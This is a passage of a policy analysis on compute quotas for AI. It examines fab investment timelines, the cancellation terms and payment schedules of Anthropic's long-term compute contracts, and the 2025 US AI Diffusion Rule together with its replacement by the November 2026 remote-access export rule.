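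### Why fabs need longer notice

An advanced fab costs more than $20 billion, and the structure accounts for only $4 billion to $6 billion of that, according to Exyte. Most of the rest goes to equipment. The Abilene data center also costs tens of billions, but its owners can spread the spending over eight buildings and order the chips late. A fab owner has to buy most of the equipment before selling any chips.

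Fabs also earn money over a longer period. TSMC started volume production at 3 nm in late 2022, and SemiWiki notes that the process is approaching the five-year mark, when TSMC has written off the cost of the equipment. TSMC's finance chief said in April that margins are generally very high after that point. The company is still adding 3 nm fabs, including one in Japan that should start production in 2028.

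Adding five years of depreciation to the time for construction and ramp-up gives about eight to ten years from the decision to build until the owner has recovered the cost. Regulators could not sensibly give that much notice of a change in quota. If algorithms improved at 3× a year, the effective compute allowed by a fixed quota would grow more than 6,000-fold in eight years. It would grow 27-fold to 243-fold in the three to five years until full output, compared with sixfold over the 20 months that would have covered construction at Abilene.

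Other industries rely on the same fabs. Arizona has supplied Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). If a sudden cap on AI chips led TSMC to cancel a fab, phone and car makers would lose future supply too. But those customers give TSMC another use for the fab, so it may not need protection for as long as it takes to recover the fab's whole cost. It mainly needs enough time to find other buyers. Customers plan their chips two to three years ahead, so that may be a more realistic notice period, although a quota's effect would still grow 9-fold to 27-fold in that time.

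### A cap announced halfway through construction

Suppose TSMC builds a fab for $20 billion, spending $5 billion on the structure and $15 billion on equipment, and plans to use 60% of its capacity for AI chips. On Exyte's American schedule, construction runs from month 14 to month 38. In month 26, the government announces a cap that will halve the fab's AI output from the day it opens. That frees 30% of the fab's capacity. The table shows how much of the investment would lie idle, depending on how much of the freed capacity other customers take.

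| | Others take none | Others take half | Others take all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle share of the fab | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Idle investment if TSMC must keep all the tools | $6 billion | $3 billion | $0 |
| Idle investment if TSMC can cancel or move the unused tools | $1.5 billion | $0.75 billion | $0 |

Halfway through construction, few tools would be in place. At the second Arizona fab, the building was complete months before the first tools arrived. If the cap applied only to the United States, TSMC could send the tools to one of the 13 fabs and packaging plants it is building in Taiwan, and the loss would be close to the figure in the bottom row. A worldwide cap would make this harder, because every chipmaker would be trying to cancel orders at once.

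The loss at a particular fab could also be larger. If the cap covered all of TSMC's output, the company could choose where to cut and might well start with its more expensive American fabs. If the example fab made no AI chips and found no new customers, 60% of it would be idle. That share represents an investment of $12 billion, or $3 billion if TSMC could move the tools.

Much of the capacity is technically easy to switch between chip types. AI processors, phone processors and ordinary computer processors (CPUs) can use the same manufacturing process with different masks (the plates that carry each chip's circuit pattern). TSMC already balances its wafers between CPUs, graphics chips and other AI processors. It can also convert some equipment between process generations, and is converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm production in Taiwan. Packaging lines built to attach HBM would be harder to reuse,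 since phone chips don't need it.

Demand is a bigger obstacle. AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, so most of its business was still in other chips. Supply is tight now, so other customers would probably take some of the capacity freed by a cap. But higher memory prices have weakened sales of PCs and cheaper phones, and AI's share of revenue is rising. In January, TSMC forecast that through 2029 its revenue would grow by more than 50% a year from AI accelerators and about 25% a year overall. At those rates from 2025, AI accelerators would make up 40% to 50% of revenue by 2029. A later cap would therefore leave TSMC with more capacity to sell to other customers, who would make up a smaller share of its business.

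CPU production would fill some of the freed capacity. AI agents have increased demand for CPUs in data centers, and TSMC leaves CPUs out of its AI revenue because it can't tell which ones will go into AI servers and which into ordinary servers. A regulator would have the same difficulty. If CPUs didn't count towards the cap, TSMC would lose less money, but some of the freed capacity would still be used to supply AI data centers.

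### The security cost of protecting fabs

If a state left an agreement on compute, a fab that had switched to phone chips could return to AI chips much faster than anyone could build a new fab, because its tools and staff would already be in place. A guarantee that keeps a fab running therefore preserves the state's ability to expand AI chip production quickly.

Suppose the fab processes 20,000 wafers a month. The 30% freed by the cap would then be 72,000 wafers a year. A standard 12-inch wafer fits at most 88 chips of 800 square millimeters. If 50 of them worked, the freed capacity could produce 3.6 million working chips a year, more than five times Epoch AI's estimate of the number of AI chips at xAI's Colossus campus. Some AI processors combine two such chips, which would halve the count. Protecting an existing data center preserves a fixed amount of compute, but a protected fab could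 keep adding chips at this rate every year. Long guarantees are therefore riskier for fabs than for data centers, even though fab owners have the stronger financial case for them.

A government could reduce the risk by guaranteeing the fab's right to operate but not its right to make AI chips. TSMC could then plan on revenue from phones and CPUs, while the AI share could be revised at shorter notice. The agreement could also limit packaging and HBM more strictly than wafers, since a state leaving it would need all three. But these limits would have to cover every supplier. Wei said in July that TSMC welcomed a rival packaging technology, EMIB-T, because it would give customers another way to finish their chips.

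## Anthropic's long-term compute contracts

AI companies that rent computing power can lose as much from a quota as companies that own their data centers, because they commit in advance to years of payments. Anthropic's *S-1/A-2*, the November 10 amendment to the registration statement for its planned share listing, reports $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion.

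Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic commits early because it has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. The company loses customers to competitors if it orders too little and may be unable to pay if it orders too much. Amodei said it plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. That offers some protection against weak demand, but a quota could stop Anthropic from using capacity even when demand was strong.

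### Types of contract

Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays a minimum whether or not it uses what it bought. Anthropic has such contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft worth at least $276.2 billion in total, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. For example, if it had spent only $100 billion with Google when that contract ended in July 2033, it would owe about $21 billion more, subject to some adjustments.

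Anthropic also leases chips, mostly through the chip company Broadcom. It has agreed to buy more capacity based on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for this capacity but leaves the estimate out of its table of obligations. The final amount depends on delivery, pricing and how Anthropic deploys the chips.

Other leases have not started. TeraWulf, a data center company, will deliver about 401 MW to Anthropic in Kentucky during 2027 and 2028 under a 20-year lease, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic owes rent on such a site for far longer than any chip in it will last.

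The table shows how Anthropic can end its largest contracts. It draws on Sean; Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026); and a Reuters report on KSL, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be*.

| Supplier | Amount | Ways to end the contract early |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the problem |
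| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the problem |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by mid-2033 | The same for Microsoft; Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion | One side defaults |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion by 2029 | Either side gives 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

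Some other commitments may never take effect. In its November 2 filing, quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic put its total commitments at $895.4 billion. Of this, $213.8 billion depended on conditions such as a supplier finding financing or a site, or fell under contracts with termination rights. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building.

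### What happens if the law changes

None of these accounts mentions a change in law as a ground for ending a contract, though such a clause could still exist. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists a chip lease and several financing agreements among the contracts Anthropic published, but no cloud contracts. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial terms.

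If a contract has no clause on changes in law, which company bears the loss from a quota may depend on what the quota forbids. Suppose a use limit stopped Anthropic from training new models on Google's chips. Google could still deliver the capacity and Anthropic could still pay for it, so Anthropic would probably still owe the minimum payment. But if a hardware limit stopped Microsoft from installing new chips, Microsoft could not deliver, and Anthropic could cancel that part of the contract. Microsoft would then bear the loss, unless it could get out of its own leases and chip orders.

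### Why the published totals differ

In September, The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* put the total at little more than half of the November figure. The Reuters report gave a similar total of $518 billion, the sum of the amounts it listed for six partners: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. The three cloud minimums and the Broadcom leases make up 80% of that total, which matches the share Anthropic described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

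Several of these deals then grew. With the later figures for Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, the deals with the same six partners total about $578 billion. Most of the remaining $323 billion or so presumably comes from suppliers and leases that the September totals left out.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, left the overall total blank. Two *Fortune* articles published on the same day gave different estimates. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) put the total at up to $567 billion. Anthropic disclosed the $895.4 billion total a week later, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*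 (Rijo, 2026).

A regulator who wanted to exempt committed compute would have to choose one of these definitions. The widest includes contracts that Anthropic could leave within months, and the three cloud minimums make up less than a third of its total.

### How much Anthropic would still owe when a quota changed

The $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030 almost certainly includes the $70.7 billion due in the first 12 months, because Anthropic expects substantially all of the remaining commitments to come due between 2031 and 2045. Subtracting the first-year amount gives the following schedule.

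| Period | Obligations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Suppose a government sets a quota on September 30, 2026, and Anthropic signs no new contracts. If payments are spread evenly within each period, this is how much Anthropic would still owe when the government revised the quota.

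| Quota revised after | Still owed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $830 billion | 92% |
| 3 years | $596 billion | 66% |
| 5 years | $427 billion | 47% |

The five-year figure is probably too high. The three cloud contracts all end by 2036, so most payments after 2030 will probably come in the early years. If Anthropic kept paying at the 2027–2030 rate through September 2031, the five-year share would be 40%. Treating the $70.7 billion as separate from the $451.6 billion would also lower the five-year share to 40%, and the three-year share to 61%.

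A longer review interval would therefore do little to protect these contracts. After five years, Anthropic would still owe 40% to 47% of the total. Over the same period, a fixed quota would come to allow 243 times as much effective compute if algorithms improved 3× a year.

These shares measure how much Anthropic would still owe, which is much more than a quota would waste, because a revised quota would usually forbid only part of the use and some commitments are conditional. On the November 2 figures, about $616 billion of the $826 billion left after one year would be firm. Even that may be too high, because Anthropic probably did not count most of its SpaceXAI spending as conditional or terminable. The SpaceXAI deal alone would cost about $12 billion between the last exit date and September 2027, but Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion under all its conditional or terminable arrangements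 in the year to September 2027.

Sean calculates that the minimum payments under Anthropic's contract with Google average $16.5 billion a year. If a quota took effect without notice at the end of September 2029 and barred Anthropic from using half of the contracted capacity, Anthropic would pay about $32 billion for unusable compute by July 2033. Two years' notice would reduce this to about $15 billion.

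Google would lose less than that if it released Anthropic from the payments. If Google writes off chips in equal parts over five years, chips it installed three years before the quota would have 40% of their cost left to recover, or half if it writes them off over six years. Google would also save electricity, and it could cancel or reuse chips meant for the last years of the contract. A regulator who compensated owners for unrecovered chip costs would therefore pay much less than one who covered whole contracts.

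### Who would bear the loss

Anthropic would bear the loss first under the cloud minimums, and it might struggle to pass the cost on to its customers. Kahn notes that many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. If a quota barred a third of its compute and revenue fell by a third, while the bill stayed the same, that figure would rise to 87 cents. The increase could be smaller, because Anthropic could leave the SpaceXAI deal first and because a quota that covered every developer would make AI services scarcer and perhaps more expensive. Anthropic also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

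If Anthropic ran short of money, its cloud providers would share the loss. Zinner points out that a minimum payment entitles a supplier to the money but doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will have it. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, and this year Google bought about $10 billion more and Amazon about $5 billion more. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, reports that Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter. A quota that hurt Anthropic could reduce the value of those shares just as its payments became less certain. But both companies have many other customers and could move some of the chips to work that the quota allowed.

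Broadcom has taken on more of the risk than a chipmaker normally would. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic instead of cash for the chip leases. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "breach period". Interest is added to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of notes at 9% would grow to $1.56 billion in five years. If a quota made the chips useless to Anthropic, Broadcom could be left with a large claim on a weakened company.

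A separate company bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The lenders would therefore depend on Broadcom for the guaranteed debt, and on Anthropic and the resale value of the chips for the remaining $6 billion or so. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which described the financing before it closed, reported that Broadcom's support covered the senior notes but not the $4.5 billion of junior notes.

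A quota could make it harder for smaller cloud companies to borrow even before it took effect. Nscale, another supplier, has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. In the November 2 filing, Anthropic warned investors that suppliers might delay, reprice or fail to deliver capacity if they couldn't borrow. If a government proposed a quota for 2029, lenders might refuse to fund a data center in 2027, even if the final quota would have allowed it. A long notice period wouldn't prevent this unless the government also gave a reasonably firm figure at the start.

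### OpenAI and the chipmakers

OpenAI shares some of the risk with other companies. At Abilene, for example, Oracle would still owe rent and be left with idle chips if OpenAI stopped paying. Reuters compared Anthropic's September total with the $500 billion planned for Stargate, but the two are not directly comparable. Anthropic's total consists of its own obligations, whereas Stargate's is a plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX.

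AMD has agreed to supply Anthropic with computing capacity that Anthropic expects to be worth more than $20 billion, and to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares. The supply deal depends on agreed prices, financing and other terms. But because TSMC plans its capacity years ahead, a chip designer may have to reserve production before it knows whether a conditional order will go through. If a quota then stopped the order, the designer would have to find another buyer or try to get out of its deal with TSMC.

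### Should a quota exempt existing contracts?

Companies that signed contracts when they could already foresee regulation have a weaker claim to protection. In September, Amodei publicly called for slower capability gains, and Anthropic and Google were still amending their contract in October. Anthropic's minimum payment to Google rose from $114.5 billion in the October 26 filing to $121.3 billion in the November 2 filing. In the November 2 filing, Anthropic also told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. It could therefore hardly claim that limits on AI development were a complete surprise.

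A company could reasonably expect rules on testing and audits without foreseeing a cap on its chips, let alone the cap's size or date. A cut-off date would be fairer than judging what each company foresaw. The government could protect contracts signed before it published a specific proposal and announce that later ones would get no exemption. Buyers and suppliers would then have a reason to specify in their contracts who pays if a quota changes.

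The lower price of long contracts also weakens the case for compensation. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter and told investors that such compute currently costs significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Part of that premium may reflect the current shortage, but part presumably pays for flexibility. A company that chose a long contract accepted more risk in return for a lower price. If the government later covered its losses, the company would keep the discount without bearing the risk.

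Resale could reduce the loss. Willison (2026) quotes a prospectus in which SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, describes renting part of the Colossus sites to Anthropic while using compute there for its own models. If a quota limited only Anthropic, its suppliers could probably find other tenants for the chips. If the quota covered every company, resale would work only under a use limit, and prices would fall if many companies moved their chips to the same permitted work at once. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's contracts let it sublet compute it cannot use.

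An exemption for signed contracts would also encourage companies to sign more of them, much as they might overbuild before a review, and they could do so quickly. Under the deal described in SpaceX's June prospectus, either side could give notice from about August 2026. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that by October an amended deal had moved the first notice date to January 2027 and raised the monthly payment from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion at full delivery. The two companies had commercial reasons for the change, since Anthropic needed compute, but companies seeking an exemption could amend their contracts in the same way.

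Regulators could limit this by counting only what a company would still owe if it gave notice on the cut-off date. The SpaceXAI deal would then count as a few months of payments instead of $120.5 billion. Regulators would also need contracts and delivery records from both sides, because public filings are incomplete. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's November 10 prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. The prospectus did not name Akamai, a cloud company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion.

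## The US chip allocations of 2025

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration set compute quotas that limited most countries' imports of advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the quotas in what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau could apply them worldwide because the leading chips depend on American technology. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply, so the quotas never bound anyone. But the bureau had to choose how far ahead to set them, and investors have since had to plan around a series of replacements.

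### Quotas for countries and companies

The rule sorted countries into three tiers, listed in the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could import chips without limit. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal. Every other country, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Brazil, fell into the middle tier and received a quota.

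The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave each middle-tier country 790 million TPP (total processing performance) to cover 2025 through 2027. Officials would normally approve licenses until a country reached that limit and then refuse the rest. A country that used up its quota in 2025 would have to wait until 2028 for more. A government that gave Washington certain assurances could get up to twice as much.

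Companies could also apply for their own allowances. A company that passed a security review could install a set amount of computing power in each country, and this allowance rose on a published schedule. Its chips did not count towards the country's quota, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's FAQ, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Small orders needed no license and did not count either.

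| Limit | Million TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| The same country with full assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 |
| Approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Approved company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| Approved company in one country, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| Approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |
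| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |

Because of these exceptions, the country quota did not cap the total computing power in a country. If 30 buyers each used the small-order exemption in full for a year, they would import more than the country's three-year quota.

Approved companies from the top tier, such as the large American cloud providers, could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power in middle-tier countries, and no more than 7% in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Because these limits were shares of each company's total, they would not need revising as the industry grew. A company with a million H100-equivalents could install 70,000 of them in Malaysia, and if it doubled its total, it could install 140,000 there.

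The bureau also built an automatic adjustment into its export controls on trained models. The controls covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but exempted any trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). As open-weight models improved, the exemption could cover more closed models without a new rule. The chip quotas for countries had no such adjustment.

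### From TPP to chips

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 989.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,830. Dividing 790 million by 15,830 gives roughly 49,900 chips.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, estimated in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the chips in a country's quota would cost about $1.25 billion. The Abilene campus has about 20 times as much computing power as the quota allows. With the same computing power per megawatt as Abilene, a country's quota would need only about 40 MW.

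CSIS also calculated that the quota would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 13,200 GB300s, and concluded that the caps would become more restrictive as chips improved. That is misleading, because 13,200 GB300s have the same TPP as 50,000 H100s. The quota would shrink only relative to what American companies were installing.

In absolute terms, the quota would become more generous. If a country put all 50,000 H100-equivalents into one cluster and ran it at 40% of its top speed, the cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days. If algorithms improved at 3× a year, by the end of 2027 the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about two days.

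Whether this drift matters depends on the quota's purpose. According to CSIS, the bureau wanted to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier. A quota with this aim could stay unchanged for several years, because better algorithms also help American developers and so don't necessarily close the gap. If the aim were to stop anyone from training a model above a fixed level of danger, the same quota would fail much sooner.

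### A three-year roadmap

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, US export rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely" but also have "the flexibility to be adapted". The Bureau of Industry and Security quotes both phrases in the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau tried to satisfy both by publishing quotas for three years and leaving later ones undecided.

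In its public answers, the Bureau of Industry and Security said this "three-year roadmap" would give industry predictability. It declined to set quotas for later years because national security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were changing. In the regulatory text, the bureau promised only that officials would review the allocations for those years annually.

The roadmap covered three years and had a fixed end date, so later investors had less time left. The table compares a site that has power and takes 29 months to build, as the Abilene campus did, with a site that has to wait four years for a grid connection.

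| Money committed | Quotas known for | Site with power opens | Site waiting for power opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 36 months | June 2027 | January 2029 |
| January 2026 | 24 months | June 2028 | January 2030 |
| January 2027 | 12 months | June 2029 | January 2031 |

Only the first site with power would open before the published quotas ran out, and its owner would then have about six months of certainty left. The site waiting for power would open a year after the last known quota, even if its owner had committed the money in the month the bureau published the rule.

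A four-year wait for electricity is typical of busy American markets, but some middle-tier countries may connect data centers faster. CSIS cites SemiAnalysis figures that show Malaysia's capacity growing from 100 MW in 2023 to about 3.5 GW in 2027, which would be hard to achieve if every project waited four years. Still, a developer would have needed to start by about July 2025 to finish a campus like Abilene before 2028.

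The bureau could have avoided the shrinking horizon by adding a new year to the end of the roadmap each January, so that investors always knew the quotas for the next three years. A four-year project would still have opened a year after the last published quota, and the bureau would have had to commit to quotas for 2028 on the evidence available in early 2026.

Even a known quota would not have guaranteed chips to a particular data center. License applicants had to submit a purchase order, and the bureau would generally license only the quantity in the order, which it counted toward the country's quota. If a developer planned to buy chips at the end of construction, competitors could therefore use up the quota first. Companies with their own allowances did not have this problem, at least until the schedule ended in 2027.

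An import quota also puts different assets at risk than a cap on operating chips does. Under the 2025 allocations, a data center's owner could keep running any chips already in the country, so the asset likely to be stranded was a finished building with no chips to put in it. At Abilene, the building accounts for about half the total cost.

The bureau gave longer notice for changes that take longer to make. Exporters had four months, until May 15, 2025, before they needed licenses. Data center owners had a year, until January 15, 2026, to meet the main security requirements for their buildings, networks and staff.

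### The dispute over the middle tier

Chip and AI executives said that the rule would hold back development, and European Union officials feared losing access to chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The EU had particular reason to object because the rule put its members in different tiers. Germany and France could import freely, but Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal had quotas.

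CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most. It was on course to become the world's third-largest data center market by 2026, and much of its planned capacity was for Nvidia's AI chips. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have put the company over the 7% limit. Oracle could have stayed within the limit by growing faster elsewhere, but each extra unit of computing power in Malaysia would have required about 13 units in other countries.

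Some middle-tier buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a license for every advanced chip. The rule would have let them place small orders without one.

The Biden White House made its case for the allocations in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It argued that the United States should not move such a critical technology offshore and that the world's AI should run on American systems. It also warned that hostile countries were already using AI for surveillance and could use it for cyberattacks. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council until 2024, told Tom's Hardware that the main goal was to keep as much of the world's AI compute as possible in data centers the US government trusts.

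Defenders of the rule also said that it would affect few countries, because more than 75% of AI data center capacity was already in top-tier countries. CSIS replied that this ignored countries such as Malaysia, India and the United Arab Emirates, which had planned for more compute. Past investment is also a poor guide to how a quota will affect future investment, because a country with little capacity in 2025 could still have had several large projects waiting for power.

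It is harder to tell whether quotas would push these countries towards Chinese chips. McGuire argued that the alternative to American AI chips was having none at all. CSIS agreed that China's Huawei could not fill the gap soon, since it was one or two generations behind and short of manufacturing capacity. It worried more about a gradual shift, in which middle-tier countries would cooperate on their own chips and software and rely more on open models, many of them Chinese. These positions are compatible, since McGuire was describing the present market and CSIS a possible later one. A government planning a data center for 2030 would have to consider both without knowing its American quota for that year.

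### Withdrawal without repeal

On May 13, 2025, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, told its staff not to enforce it and promised a replacement. It did not formally repeal the rule for another 18 months. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* still described the rule as legally in effect.

This left companies relying on an announcement instead of a change in the law, as Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who once ran US export administration, pointed out in Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing*. The government was ignoring the quotas in practice, but they were still in the text that exporters normally rely on. The repeal also involved parts of the rule that had written earlier official guidance into law, and companies were unsure about those parts, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim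 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The administration tried once to introduce a general replacement, in March 2026, when the Commerce Department proposed a tiered licensing system for AI chips. It withdrew the plan a little over a week later, after objections from the US AI industry.

A separate Commerce Department rule, issued in January 2026, let companies apply to sell China chips on the level of Nvidia's H200, but only up to half the volume they sold to American customers. Like the 7% limit, this cap was a share, so it would grow with the American market without a scheduled review. Chinese buyers could not know the size of the quota in advance because it depended on American sales.

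### The November 2026 rule

The formal repeal came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. The new rule has no country quotas and mainly targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centers instead of importing them.

An exporter now needs a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere if the exporter knows that the center will provide significant computing power to a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents. Those chips would use about 0.6 MW at Abilene's ratio, so almost any large AI contract would exceed the threshold. The bureau adds together the computing power of linked sites, so operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between them.

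The bureau also requires a license for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Oracle would therefore be much better off in Malaysia than under the 7% limit, while a Malaysian competitor would need a license for each purchase.

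The remote access control works more like a limit on use than on hardware, because it depends on which customer the chips serve. It still applies after the chips arrive, so an owner who later starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold needs a license, even if the original export was legal. Owners who were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

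For some data centers, this is a large change at short notice. CSIS reported that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was expected to lease 628 MW in Malaysia by 2027. The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media, so part of that capacity may not need a license. An owner who lost a Chinese tenant could also rent the chips to someone else.

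Morrison Foerster advised data center operators that the bureau had made contestable statements about the legal status of past projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. If those statements hold up, owners could face legal risk for contracts they believed were lawful when they signed them. Advance notice of future changes, however long, would not protect them from that risk.

Outside events probably influenced the rule's timing. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had by then stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive. But the Commerce Department was already considering a similar rule in August, so the scandal may have affected the date more than the content. The Bureau of Industry and Security's own statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American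 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributed the rule to rapid advances in cloud computing.

The notice that companies received varied widely.

| Date | Change | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | Bureau issues country and company quotas | Four months for licenses, a year for the main security requirements |
| May 13, 2025 | Bureau stops enforcement before it begins | None |
| March 2026 | Commerce Department proposes tiered licensing | Withdrawn after just over a week |
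| November 19, 2026 | Bureau licenses remote access and exports to five more countries | Four days after its announcement; 90 days for existing services |

### How investors responded

Wolf said that companies already shipping chips or running data centers carried on largely as normal, but that the uncertainty affected new projects. A company could decide to build in a country and find a week or a year later that Washington had cut off the chip supply. According to Tom's Hardware, some businesses held back from investing abroad for this reason, while others hurried to make money before the rules changed again. Both happened in Southeast Asia, which still attracted more than $55 billion of investment in 2025.

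This evidence is limited. Demand for AI compute was already growing quickly, and the investment total does not separate companies that hurried from those that would have built anyway, so it does not show how much companies would have spent under stable rules. Wolf's account is informed, but it comes from a lawyer who advises on export controls, not from a survey of investors.

Both responses make sense for companies at different stages. A company that could get chips quickly had a reason to import them before a tighter rule arrived. The Diffusion Rule encouraged this, because chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the quotas and companies had four months before they needed the new licenses. A company that would not need chips for several years could not protect itself by importing early. It would have to pay for land, power and construction first, so waiting for clearer rules was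 safer.

Suppose two Malaysian companies committed to data centers in May 2025, just after the bureau dropped the quotas. If one built its data center as fast as the first building at Abilene was built, it would have opened in September 2026 with its chips already in place. If the other took 24 months, it would open in May 2027 and would probably need a license for any chips that had not yet arrived. Both would have made the same decision on the same information, but the second would face a much greater risk because its construction took eight months longer.

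The November rule makes it less useful for companies that serve Chinese customers to install chips early, because they now need a license for the service even if the chips are already in place. Companies that serve other customers still have the old incentive to install early, and companies in countries that the bureau might add to its list of five have a new reason to import early.

### Quota length and the change of government

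The Diffusion Rule's withdrawal provides little evidence about whether three years was the right length for a quota. No country reached an enforced limit, and officials never held the first annual review. The rule failed because a new administration rejected it. If the roadmap had covered five or ten years, the bureau could still have withdrawn it on the same day.

Investors also had good reason to doubt the quotas from the start. The outgoing administration issued them as an interim rule a week before it left office, and the new one could change them before companies had to comply. Perkins Coie warned its clients at the time that the final version might differ. A developer who relied on the published figures for 2027 therefore depended on the new administration's policy as well as the bureau's timetable.

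The gap between the roadmap and construction times does not depend on politics. Even if the Biden administration had won another term and kept every promise in the rule, a campus that waited four years for power would have opened under an unknown quota. The bureau stopped at 2027 because officials could not foresee the state of AI in 2028, and that would have been true under any government. Both points are better evidence about quota length than the rule's withdrawal is.

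The change of government explains only part of the instability, because each administration also revised its own rules. The Biden administration amended the rule on January 16, three days after issuing it, to tighten the conditions for some license exceptions. In September 2025, the Trump administration extended export restrictions to affiliates of companies on its lists, and in November it suspended that extension for a year. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published that day, delayed the restrictions by only two more months.

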